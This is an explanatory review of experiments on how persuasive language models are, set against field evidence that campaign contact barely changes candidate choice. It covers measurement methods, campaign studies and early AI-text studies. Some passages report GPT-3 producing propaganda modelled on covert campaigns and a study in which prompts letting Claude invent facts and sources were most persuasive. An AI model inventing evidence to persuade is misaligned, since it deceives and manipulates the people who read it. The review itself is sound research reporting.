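# How persuasive language models are, measured against the near-zero effects of political campaigns

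## What a persuasion effect is and how it is measured

A persuasion effect is the average difference in a view or choice between people randomly assigned to receive a persuasive message and people randomly assigned to a control group, who receive something else. The message can be a leaflet, a television advertisement, a volunteer's talk on the doorstep, or a conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Political scientists and psychologists have long run experiments to measure this effect, and AI researchers have done so since about 2023.

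Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 experiments on real campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots argue political issues with British adults, and one conversation with a leading model moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Both results can be right, because the first study measured choice of candidate and the second measured opinions on issues.

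### Random assignment and the control group

Randomly choosing who gets a message makes the people who get it similar, on average, to those who don't, even in traits nobody recorded. Any later difference between the groups must come from the message or from chance. Chance matters less as more people take part, which is why the samples run to thousands. Comparing people who talk politics with chatbots to people who don't would show little, because the two groups already differ in age, schooling and interest in politics.

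A persuasion study needs a control group even if it asks the same people for their views before and after the message. People reconsider when a survey makes them answer twice, and some simply pick a slightly different point on the scale the second time. The control group does this too, so subtracting its average change from that of the group that received the message leaves what the message added. The subtraction doesn't remove the distortion that arises because participants who have just heard ten minutes of arguments for a policy can probably guess which answer the experimenters wanted.

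Persuasion studies use different controls. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used an active control, which is a similar activity without the persuasion. Its control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched an unrelated video or, for one issue, sometimes looked at a blank page. Unlike a blank page, an active control also removes from the estimate any effect of merely chatting with a friendly machine.

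Some striking figures are reported without subtracting the control group's result. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human persuader. Comparing the AI and human rates is fair, but the 48% is not itself a persuasion effect, because some opponents would have changed their answer after an unrelated chat. Measured against the control group, the AI's effect in the first experiment was about 13 points on a 0–100 scale.

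### Survey experiments, field experiments and forced exposure

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, show them the message and question them afterwards. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran a typical one, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some watched an unrelated video, some watched a three-minute film of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay, and the rest chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. Everyone then answered three policy questions, and 3,412 of them answered again five weeks later.

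Participants in such a study cannot ignore the message, a condition called forced exposure. Chen and colleagues told participants to watch the film carefully, and in a second experiment they locked the page for the first 30 seconds. The degree of compulsion varies. The British participants of 2025 had to complete only two turns of conversation to collect their fee but stayed for seven on average, so much of their exposure was voluntary. However, they had already agreed to take a survey, and few voters encounter political messages that way.

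A field experiment measures persuasion among real voters in ordinary life. A campaign randomly chooses which voters on a list to contact and sends them canvassers or mail. Researchers later ask both the chosen voters and the rest whom they support. Some people throw the leaflet away or do not open the door. If one household in five answers and the conversation moves those voters by 5 percentage points, the average effect across the whole group chosen for contact is only 1 point. Analysts who know who answered can divide by the share reached to recover the 5-point effect, so it is worth checking whether a published figure describes everyone the campaign tried to contact or only those who listened.

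Kalla and Broockman treat it as obvious that attempts at persuasion have smaller effects in a real contest than in "artificial survey environments". They wanted to know whether the effects are merely smaller or almost nonexistent. Survey experiments cannot answer that, but they can isolate a message's effect on people who take it in, cheaply and with little noise. Researchers can also use them to compare dozens of messages or models under the same conditions.

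The two kinds of study also tend to measure different things. The field experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled for general elections concern votes for candidates, while most AI experiments measure agreement with a policy. The two can be only loosely related. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), the political scientist Zaller reviews evidence that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote.

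Even studies of AI persuasion measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies suitable for pooling, which together measured attitude change, intentions, compliance, policy support and how persuasive people judged a message to be. The last is the weakest measure of persuasion. Chen and colleagues point out that such judgements rarely track actual persuasiveness, and they fault OpenAI for relying mainly on them when it assessed its o1 model.

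### One change in four units

Suppose ten people in a control group rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, answering 5, 15, 28, 33, 45, 50, 57, 65, 72 and 90. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, is 25 points. Ten more people, who would have given the same answers, first talk to a chatbot that argues for the policy, and each answers 5 points higher than they otherwise would have. A five-point scale divides the range into fifths, scored from 1 ("strongly disagree", 0–19) to 5 ("strongly agree", 80–100). Anyone who answers 60 or more, which corresponds to "agree" or "strongly agree", counts as a supporter.

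| Unit | Control | After the chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the 0–100 scale | 46 | 51 | 5 points |
| Average on the five-point scale | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 scale points |
| Share who support the policy | 30% | 40% | 10 percentage points |
| Standard deviations | | | 0.2 |

All four rows describe the same chat. The 10 is twice the 5 only because one person in ten was at 57, just below the cutoff for counting as a supporter. If one opponent had instead moved from 5 to 55 and no one else had changed, both averages would have risen by the same amount as they did here, but the share of supporters would not have changed.

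In real data too, similar shifts in average opinion can come with different changes in support. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbot moved opinion on college fees for undocumented immigrants by 0.476 of a scale point, and support rose by 20.3 percentage points. On the minimum wage, it moved opinion by 0.434 of a scale point, but support for its side rose by only 12.5 percentage points. On which restrooms transgender people may use, the figures were 0.212 and 6.0. A five-point scale has four steps, so one step corresponds to about 25 points on a 0–100 scale, and the three shifts come to roughly 12, 11 and 5 points. This conversion is reasonable if one accepts that the steps are equally far apart. No similar rule converts scale points into changes in support, because those depend on how many people are near the cutoff for counting as a supporter.

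The measured effect also depends on the question asked. In the first experiment, the conversations raised support by 15.5 percentage points on in-state fees, the subject of the chat (the paper's running text gives about 13). On two related questions, they raised support by 9.7 points for government help with college costs and 12.0 points for equal benefits.

Odds ratios and relative percentages also make effects look bigger than they are. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who discussed a topic with a model were more likely than the control group to end up on the model's side, with an odds ratio of 1.48. That would raise the chance from 50% to 60% for someone who was undecided, but the average increase across everyone in the study was 3.5 percentage points, because most people already leaned one way. In the 2025 British experiments, a prompt that made chatbots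 27% more persuasive raised their effect from 8.34 points to 10.60.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Forced exposure guarantees that people encounter a message, which they may not do in ordinary life. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as a sequence in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. He extended the idea to two opposing streams of messages and developed it into a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this theory, receiving a message means both being exposed to it and understanding it. According to the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.

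The people whom messages reach most easily are also the best equipped to reject them. In an invented example, attentive citizens receive a message 80% of the time and accept it 5% of the time when they do, so it persuades 4% of them. Moderately attentive citizens receive it 50% of the time and accept it 20% of the time, so it persuades 10%. Inattentive citizens receive it 10% of the time and accept it 40% of the time, so it persuades 4%. If the three groups are equally large, the message persuades 6% of the public. In a survey experiment where everybody must read it, the same message persuades about 22% of the same people, because the experiment delivers it to those who would never have come across it.

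The theory also holds that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind most easily at that moment, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it. Right after a chat, those are largely the chatbot's arguments, so a survey taken then probably measures the effect near its peak.

### From one person to a population

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on propaganda and advertising online, argues that total impact depends on the effect per person and on the number of people exposed, and that exposure varies far more. Successful content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Adding time and opposition to those two quantities gives a formula for the average change across everyone,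 including the people whom no message reached:

*population shift = reach × effect on those reached × retention − shift produced by opposing messages*

Reach is the share of the population that receives the message or has the conversation. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that researchers can still measure later. Multiplying the immediate effect by reach and retention gives a result in the same unit as the immediate effect.

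In a hypothetical country of 10 million voters, a campaign's chatbot talks to 1 million of them, or 10%. Immediately after the conversations, support for the campaign's side is 5 percentage points higher in this group than it would have been without them, a gain of 50,000 people. By polling day, 40% of the effect remains, or 20,000 people. The opposing campaign reaches 800,000 voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, but because it starts earlier, only 25% of its effect remains by polling day, so it wins back 10,000 people. The net shift is 10,000 voters, or 0.1 percentage points. If the first campaign's chatbot had been twice as persuasive, it would have added another 20,000 people to that campaign's total. If it had reached every voter, it would have added 180,000.

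The effect on those reached means the effect in ordinary life, so a figure from a survey experiment must first be multiplied by a survey-to-field discount, the fraction of the effect that would appear outside the survey. Reach can be much smaller than the audience for an advertisement. When Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a chat with their bot, 8,253 people saw it and 73 made at least two statements in a conversation with the bot.

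A zero in a campaign experiment means that the contact itself added nothing, not that each side's advertising canceled the other's. Kalla and Broockman explain that their experiments assign individual voters at random, and an opponent who doesn't know the assignments can't respond only to the voters in the contacted group. Both groups therefore experience the same opposing campaign. Opposition can still matter by making the contact itself less persuasive. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments in which hearing both sides of a debate limited or eliminated the effect of either side's framing.

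Two different claims about AI depend on these quantities. The first is that AI could decide a close election, which can take only a small effect. If the 10,000 voters in the invented country all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 20,000, and the effect would have to last only until the count. The second, much larger claim is that AI could change what a population wants. To do that, it would have to reach most of the public, have effects that last for years, and change commitments that people act on. Zaller names racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as attitudes that American leaders have often not even tried to change. The larger claim is worth examining because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, without any campaign having to recruit them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt,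 Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studies these everyday assistants, and focuses less on whether they influence users' views than on how to tell beneficial influence from harmful influence.

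## Why political scientists expect campaign persuasion to be close to zero

For *The People's Choice*, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Berelson and Gaudet repeatedly interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, before the 1940 presidential election. Few of them changed sides. Most had started with a leaning that matched their religion, income and neighbours, and the campaign strengthened that leaning or reminded them of it. A second panel study, of the 1948 election, had similar results. Joseph Klapper's review *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) argued that the mass media in general mostly reinforce opinions people already hold. Political scientists came to call this view "minimal effects".

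The panel studies had no control groups, so nobody could tell what those voters would have done without a campaign. Critics also suggested that each side's advertising might work but cancel out the other's. By the 2000s most scholars who reviewed the research had rejected the minimal-effects view. Kalla and Broockman noted that much of the evidence against it came from comparisons without random assignment, from primary elections, or from opinions measured long before anyone voted. They tested the view again with experiments on real campaigns, and the near-zero average effect they found on general-election votes is the minimal-effects baseline.

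### The 49 experiments

Kalla and Broockman began with 40 existing studies of how mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, and television and online advertisements affect people's choice of candidate. Most of the studies used random assignment, and a few were natural experiments. Where the data allowed, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect on the people the campaign reached, so the near-zero result is not explained by people failing to answer the door.

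The 29 estimates of the effect of contact in the last two months before a general election average 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate the average into one voter persuaded in about 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Only two of the 29 estimates differ from zero by more than chance would easily produce, roughly what one would expect if contact had no effect and journals slightly preferred positive results. The experiments that randomized whole precincts and did not rely on survey answers averaged −0.02 points.

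The interval is narrow largely because of one large mail experiment, which estimated an effect of 0.01 points with a margin of about half a point either way. Evidence on personal contact was much weaker. The eight existing studies of phone calls and doorstep visits close to an election averaged −2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1.7, so the true effect could have been a useful gain or a sizeable backlash. This gap mattered because research on turnout suggests that face-to-face conversation is the most effective kind of contact.

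Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016. According to *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, the canvassers came from Working America, the community affiliate of the American labour federation AFL-CIO. Working America first recruited voters by mail into online surveys with dozens of questions on social, cultural and political subjects, so that respondents would be less likely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then visited their homes with either a persuasive script or a placebo script. The two scripts were identical until the canvasser had identified the voter, so the researchers could compare voters who answered the door and got the persuasive script with voters who answered and got the placebo.

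In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter's family and which candidate the voter preferred. The canvasser then described Working America as independent of the parties and explained the candidates' records on that issue. Voters in both groups were later invited to follow-up surveys, with gift cards to keep the response rate high.

These canvassers persuaded people elsewhere, so the null result is hard to attribute to poor canvassing. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week after the visit. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In North Carolina in 2016, they raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43% more than earlier experiments on doorstep visits would predict.

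In the last two months of the 2016 general election, though, randomized experiments in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri found no measurable effect of these canvassers' conversations on the choice between a Democrat and a Republican. The average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, which Kalla and Broockman convert to about a quarter of a percentage point against the canvassers' candidate, with a standard error of 1 point. Pooling these studies with all the earlier ones on personal contact gives an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. These figures are consistent with no effect, but also with one extra supporter for every 200 conversations.

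### When campaigns did persuade

Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which campaign contact seemed to work in general elections. One is when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign invests heavily in finding the voters who would mind. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate race, a pro-choice organisation surveyed voters and selected only those who supported abortion rights. Many of them didn't realise that the Republican incumbent was not consistently pro-choice. The organisation mailed them his record, which moved their votes by 3.9 percentage points. Most campaigns could not do this on a large scale, because most voters don't answer surveys.

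In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left flyers that attacked the Republican governor for supporting a law about which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested that black voters moved towards his opponent and white voters moved away, so the organisation took many white voters off its lists. In Ohio, it also used early experiments to choose whom to visit about the presidential race, and later visits appeared to move votes by 2.75 points.

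In their summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman credit this kind of targeting with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, compared with targeting by polls and intuition. They are more cautious in their journal article, where they warn that the estimates could be flukes and that the later rounds compared changes over time between voters who were and weren't visited, which requires stronger assumptions than random assignment. Their caution seems right, since these are a handful of positive results picked from dozens that were mostly null.

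The other circumstance is contact months before a general election, which often moves opinion if researchers measure the effect immediately. Some experiments surveyed the same voters again near the election or repeated the contact late in the campaign.

| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
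| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, Washington state special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

The figures are in percentage points, and only those in the first column are statistically significant. A television experiment in a governor's race followed the same pattern. The individual follow-up estimates are imprecise. The standard error in Washington was 3.4 points, so that survey alone could not show that the original effect had gone. The pooled estimates are stronger evidence that early effects fade. Early contact had an average effect of 2.13 points when researchers measured it immediately and −0.59 points when they measured it later (interval −2.52 to 1.35).

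### What advertisements do in surveys

Television takes the largest share of many American campaign budgets, but field experiments on it are scarce because they are expensive, so most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The polling company YouGov supplied a new sample in each of 29 weeks between March and election day. Some respondents watched one or two current campaign advertisements, while others watched a car-insurance advertisement. All then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote.

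On average, an advertisement moved the rating of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, so this effect could easily be zero. Participants had just watched the advertisement, and nearly all of them remembered seeing one.

A small average effect could hide large effects on some people and none on others, or gains in one group that offset losses in another. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences by party, state, stage of the campaign, sponsor and tone, and found little. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and independents moved no more than partisans. One correction in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* slightly weakens the case for uniformity. The published paper gave a probability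 of 0.96 that chance alone would produce differences in vote effects between groups of voters as large as those observed. The correct figure is 0.0961, which is still too high to meet the usual standard for claiming a real difference. The estimated spread also remains small, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

Campaigns also test their own advertisements before they buy airtime. Swayable, a technology company that runs these tests for Democratic and left-leaning groups, gave researchers its complete archive for 2018 and 2020, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. The archive, described in Political Science Now's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, covers 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. Respondents watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement, then rated how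 likely they were to vote for the candidate.

The average advertisement moved that rating by 2.3 points on a 0–100 scale in the 2018 contests for Congress and lower offices, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 contests, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The 2018 figure is the least reliable because the analysis left out "no opinion" answers. Respondents who saw no campaign video gave that answer more often, probably because they didn't know the candidates.

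The standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation more persuasive than average would persuade roughly 50% more people. Such advertisements are hard to identify without testing. The researchers coded each video for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that academics and consultants consider important, and almost none of these predicted success consistently from one election to the next.

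### Why surveys find something and the field finds almost nothing

The gap between the small effects found in survey experiments and the near-zero effects found in field experiments is narrower than it seems. An advertisement for a presidential candidate shifts survey responses by about 0.8 points. If a quarter of that effect carried over to actual votes, it would be 0.2 points, well inside the interval that Kalla and Broockman calculated for real campaigns. Field experiments can rule out large effects, but they can rarely distinguish an effect of 0.2 points from zero.

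Survey experiments still find larger effects, partly because respondents have to see the advertisement and answer within minutes. Outside a survey, the same advertisement competes with news, conversation and the other side's advertising. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that tests of isolated campaign elements probably overstate their effect because they leave out this competition, and because voters in such tests may not be thinking as partisans, as they do during a real campaign. Many survey experiments also take place outside campaigns or early in them, when Kalla and Broockman's field experiments find effects too.

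Newer field experiments have not changed this expectation. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions and compared the Democratic vote share between randomly chosen precincts. They estimated a small effect with fairly high precision. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an eight-month, $8.9 million social media advertising programme against Donald Trump, aimed at voters in five battleground states in 2020. On average, the programme did not measurably change turnout. The experiment measured turnout, so it doesn't show how many people such a programme persuades to switch candidates.

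### Party loyalty, knowledge and opposing messages

One explanation for the near-zero baseline is that most voters can already choose by party label. American voters' views on issues increasingly line up with their party, so campaigns can tell fewer of them that their own candidate disagrees with them. Evidence from contests without party labels supports this explanation. Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for ballot measures, on which citizens vote directly on a law, is 3.23 percentage points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. For primaries it is 4.51, though that interval includes zero. Flyers that Working America left in North Carolina appeared to move votes by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court, compared with about 3.5 in the race for governor. Both figures may be too high, because some voters may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered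 the survey.

Party loyalty doesn't seem to be the only reason campaigns persuade so few voters. If it were, voters without a party should be much easier to persuade, but neither Kalla and Broockman nor Coppock and colleagues found that they were. In the Swayable archive, independents moved somewhat more than partisans, but still only a little.

Another explanation is that voters have already heard what campaigns want to tell them. The more someone knows about a candidate, the less reason they have to react to a new fact. Campaign effects would then be small even among open-minded voters, so a near-zero baseline doesn't necessarily mean that voters are closed-minded. They might still respond to information they hadn't heard.

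Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested the two accounts against each other in the 2020 presidential election. The race suited this test because voters knew more about Donald Trump, the sitting president, than about Joe Biden. In four survey experiments, 113,742 people received messages about the candidates. According to the abstract in Democracy Chronicles' *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, the experiments used 291 messages, and voters were more open to information about candidates they knew less about. Party loyalty alone does not predict that difference.

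Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern in the field. In August 2016, canvassers in Ohio talked to voters about both the Senate and the presidential race. Immediately afterwards, support for the canvassers' Senate candidate was 5.9 points higher, while support for their presidential candidate had risen by about half a point. The voters had the same party loyalties in both races, but they had heard far more about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump than about the Senate candidates. The Swayable tests also fit this pattern, with larger effects in lesser races than in the presidential one. The survey evidence is limited because it measures opinion immediately, so it shows what makes people respond to a message better than it shows what they retain until they vote.

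Opposing messages may also explain why campaign effects are close to zero. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the two sides' gains cancel, but voters who have heard both sides may be less swayed by each new message. That would account for the fading effects of early contact and the failure of late contact to persuade, but so would voters having learned more by then. The two explanations are hard to separate because voters' knowledge and competition between campaigns both grow as an election approaches.

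The saturation explanation, that one more leaflet does nothing after a hundred others, has less support. Most voters in Kalla and Broockman's studies had received no other persuasive doorstep visit, and Coppock and colleagues did not find larger effects in states with little campaign advertising.

Inattention only partly explains why campaigns have so little effect. It surely limits mail and online advertisements, which people can ignore. But canvassers who spoke to voters face to face close to the election still did not change which candidate those voters chose. The advertisements in the surveys also had tiny effects on people who remembered seeing them. Voters have to receive a message to be persuaded by it, but receiving it is far from enough in a race they already understand.

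Fading explains why early gains disappear, but not why late contact fails, since late contact had no effect even when researchers measured it immediately. Of these explanations, prior knowledge fits the most evidence with the fewest exceptions. It explains why lesser-known candidates are easier to help, why late contact fails, and why the Oregon mailer worked on people who had the facts wrong. Party labels probably also make persuasion harder by giving voters a reliable way to choose a candidate, which new facts are unlikely to change.

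### Long conversations about prejudice

The best-known counterexample to minimal effects is also a doorstep experiment by Broockman and Kalla. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers in South Florida had conversations of about ten minutes with voters about transgender people. They asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider what that suggested about how transgender people are treated. The conversations reduced prejudice by more than the average decline in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012, and the effect lasted at least three months. Support for a nondiscrimination law also rose, and stayed higher after voters heard arguments against the law.

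That experiment covered only 501 voters. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three larger ones, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places about transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. In the first, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with the voter, hostile attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations and stayed lower for at least four months. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a change of about 2 points. The effect is modest for the time a trained canvasser spends, but it lasted longer than the effects of most campaign persuasion.

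These experiments measured attitudes towards a group and support for policies rather than votes for a candidate, so they don't contradict the baseline. They do show that a single conversation with a stranger can still have an effect months later. By contrast, the chatbot experiments described earlier used conversations made up largely of argument, and opinions moved much more. The two sets of results should be compared with care, partly because chatbot users volunteered for a paid study and typed their replies, while canvassers spoke to people who weren't expecting a conversation.

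### What the baseline covers

The near-zero baseline is the effect of one more campaign contact, in the last two months of an American general election, on whether people choose the Democrat or the Republican. The evidence is strongest for mail and doorstep visits and thinner for television and online advertising. The baseline does not measure the effects of a candidate's qualities, positions or press coverage, which may change votes a good deal. It also does not apply to turnout, which campaigns can reliably raise.

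The effect of one extra contact also differs from the effect of an entire campaign. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small for an experiment to detect could add up to enough votes to matter in some elections. Coppock and colleagues make the same point about advertising, since their experiments added a single advertisement to a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. A voter who switches sides also moves the margin by two votes, compared with one for a new voter.

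The near-zero baseline doesn't cover votes on issues, where field experiments clearly show that persuasion works. In one experiment, campaign groups sent mail on twelve ballot measures to voters in randomly chosen precincts. The mail moved the vote by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points on ten of the measures, enough to decide a close contest, and had almost no effect on the other two. The experiment measured these effects from precinct vote totals, so they cannot be the result of survey respondents trying to please researchers.

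Kalla and Broockman's theory suggests that persuasion should also work on obscure issues and new topics, where voters have little information and no clear party line. They did not test new topics directly, and opinions on these may move easily partly because people hold them loosely and will change them again. Even so, most AI experiments concern single policies and ask for opinions straight after the conversation. The fairest human comparison is therefore either a campaign's effect of a few points on a ballot measure or the result of an equally immediate survey test, rather than the near-zero effect of asking partisans to switch candidates.

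## Effects of single messages written by AI

The first experiments on AI persuasion used conditions that also help human persuaders. Participants read a single text on one issue, could not reply to it, and gave their views straight away. Most of the texts came from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 or from the first three generations of Claude. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, so the results only show how persuasively AI could write between 2021 and 2024.

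### The early experiments

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six short English articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles. They then showed each of 8,221 American adults articles on two of the six topics and asked how far they agreed with the main point of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Respondents also gave their views on the other four topics without reading about them, and those answers served as the control.

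Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main point, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. The persuasion effects were therefore 19 and 23 percentage points. When a person removed the two of GPT-3's 18 articles that didn't make the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was no longer distinguishable from the result for the original propaganda. Having a person rewrite the prompt in better English had a similar effect.

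With the better prompt and only the most successful of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. That figure is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the articles using the same answers they used to score them, and some articles will have done best by luck.

Effects of around 20 points are much larger than those of campaign advertising, but few Americans had a view on who would pay for the wall or why Syria was short of medical supplies. Many respondents were probably reading the claim for the first time, in an article that presented it as fact, much like voters hearing about a little-known candidate.

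Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested messages on issues people have views about. They ran three experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022 and published a preprint the following year. In the first, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of banning smoking in public places. Fifty Prolific participants who supported the ban wrote competing messages, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive. A control group read about something unrelated. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons. The third tested only AI messages, on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

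On a 0–100 scale, the AI messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and the human ones by 3.4. For the assault weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. In the third experiment, the AI messages moved opinion by 3.2 points. The confidence interval for the AI effect minus the human effect ran from −1.6 to 2.1 points for smoking and from −1.7 to 0.7 for weapons. These intervals rule out a large advantage for either kind of message, but when the whole effect is only 2 points, one kind could still be noticeably better than the other.

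The comparison also slightly favoured the AI, whose messages were longer (189 words against 158 in the first experiment, 285 against 242 in the second). The human writers were amateurs, and a speechwriter might have been more persuasive than either. About 94% of those who read an AI message in the second experiment assumed a person had written it. Readers thought the AI messages came from better informed, more logical and less angry writers, and the human messages from better storytellers.

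The messages worked best on people who already leaned towards the policy. In an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, Bai and colleagues estimated that the AI messages moved strong Republicans about 5 points less than strong Democrats. Since the average effect was 2 to 4 points, strong Republicans can hardly have moved. The human messages showed a similar pattern, so the pattern probably depends more on the readers than on who wrote the text.

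### Anthropic's measurement and its critics

In April 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a broader comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. They chose 28 topics on which few people have settled opinions, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. For each of the 56 claims, three paid participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and five Claude models wrote their own. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The score was the average change. The study had 3,832 participants.

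In Anthropic's study, the human arguments scored highest, but not statistically significantly higher than those of Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model. Each generation of Claude scored higher than the one before, although *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) suggests that making models larger adds little to the persuasiveness of single texts. Of the four prompts Anthropic's researchers tried, the one that allowed the models to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

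Chen and colleagues credit Anthropic with measuring a real change in opinion but criticize its study design in two ways. People who read human arguments were much more likely than those who read AI arguments to be repeat participants. Repeat participants may answer differently from newcomers, so part of any gap between human and AI arguments may come from who read them. Anthropic also compared average scores across all claims instead of comparing human and AI arguments for the same claim. If one group of readers got more of the claims that are easy to support, its average would rise even if the arguments were no better. How much this matters depends on how Anthropic assigned readers to claims, which Chen and colleagues found unclear.

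The control condition was weak too. Claude 2 wrote arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers barely changed their answers. But people are less certain about topics like rules for space exploration, and if asked twice they might change their answers even without reading an argument. Anthropic's scores are therefore better evidence for the order of the models than for the size of the effect. Even the order is uncertain, since only three people read each argument for each claim.

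### AI texts, human texts and advertisements

The table compares the results that have a proper control group with the advertising results from the previous section. The first column of figures gives the change in average opinion in points on a 0–100 scale, converted from five-point scales where necessary. The second gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who agree or intend to vote a certain way.

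| Message | Average opinion (0–100) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, smoking ban: AI text | 3.6 | |
| Bai and colleagues, smoking ban: human text | 3.4 | |
| Bai and colleagues, assault weapons ban: AI text | 1.8 | |
| Bai and colleagues, assault weapons ban: human text | 2.4 | |
| Bai and colleagues, four other policies: AI text | 3.2 | |
| Goldstein and colleagues, propaganda: AI text | | 19.1 |
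| Goldstein and colleagues, propaganda: human text | | 23.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, three-minute film on immigration policy | 8.7 | about 13 |
| Coppock and colleagues, presidential advertisement in 2016 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Swayable archive, presidential advertisement in 2020 | 0.8 | |

The AI texts on policy moved opinion two or three times as far as the presidential advertisements did. The amateurs' texts did too, so AI authorship can't explain the difference. The advertisements were about well-known presidential candidates, while the texts were about a single policy. AI and human messages on the same subject have similar effects.

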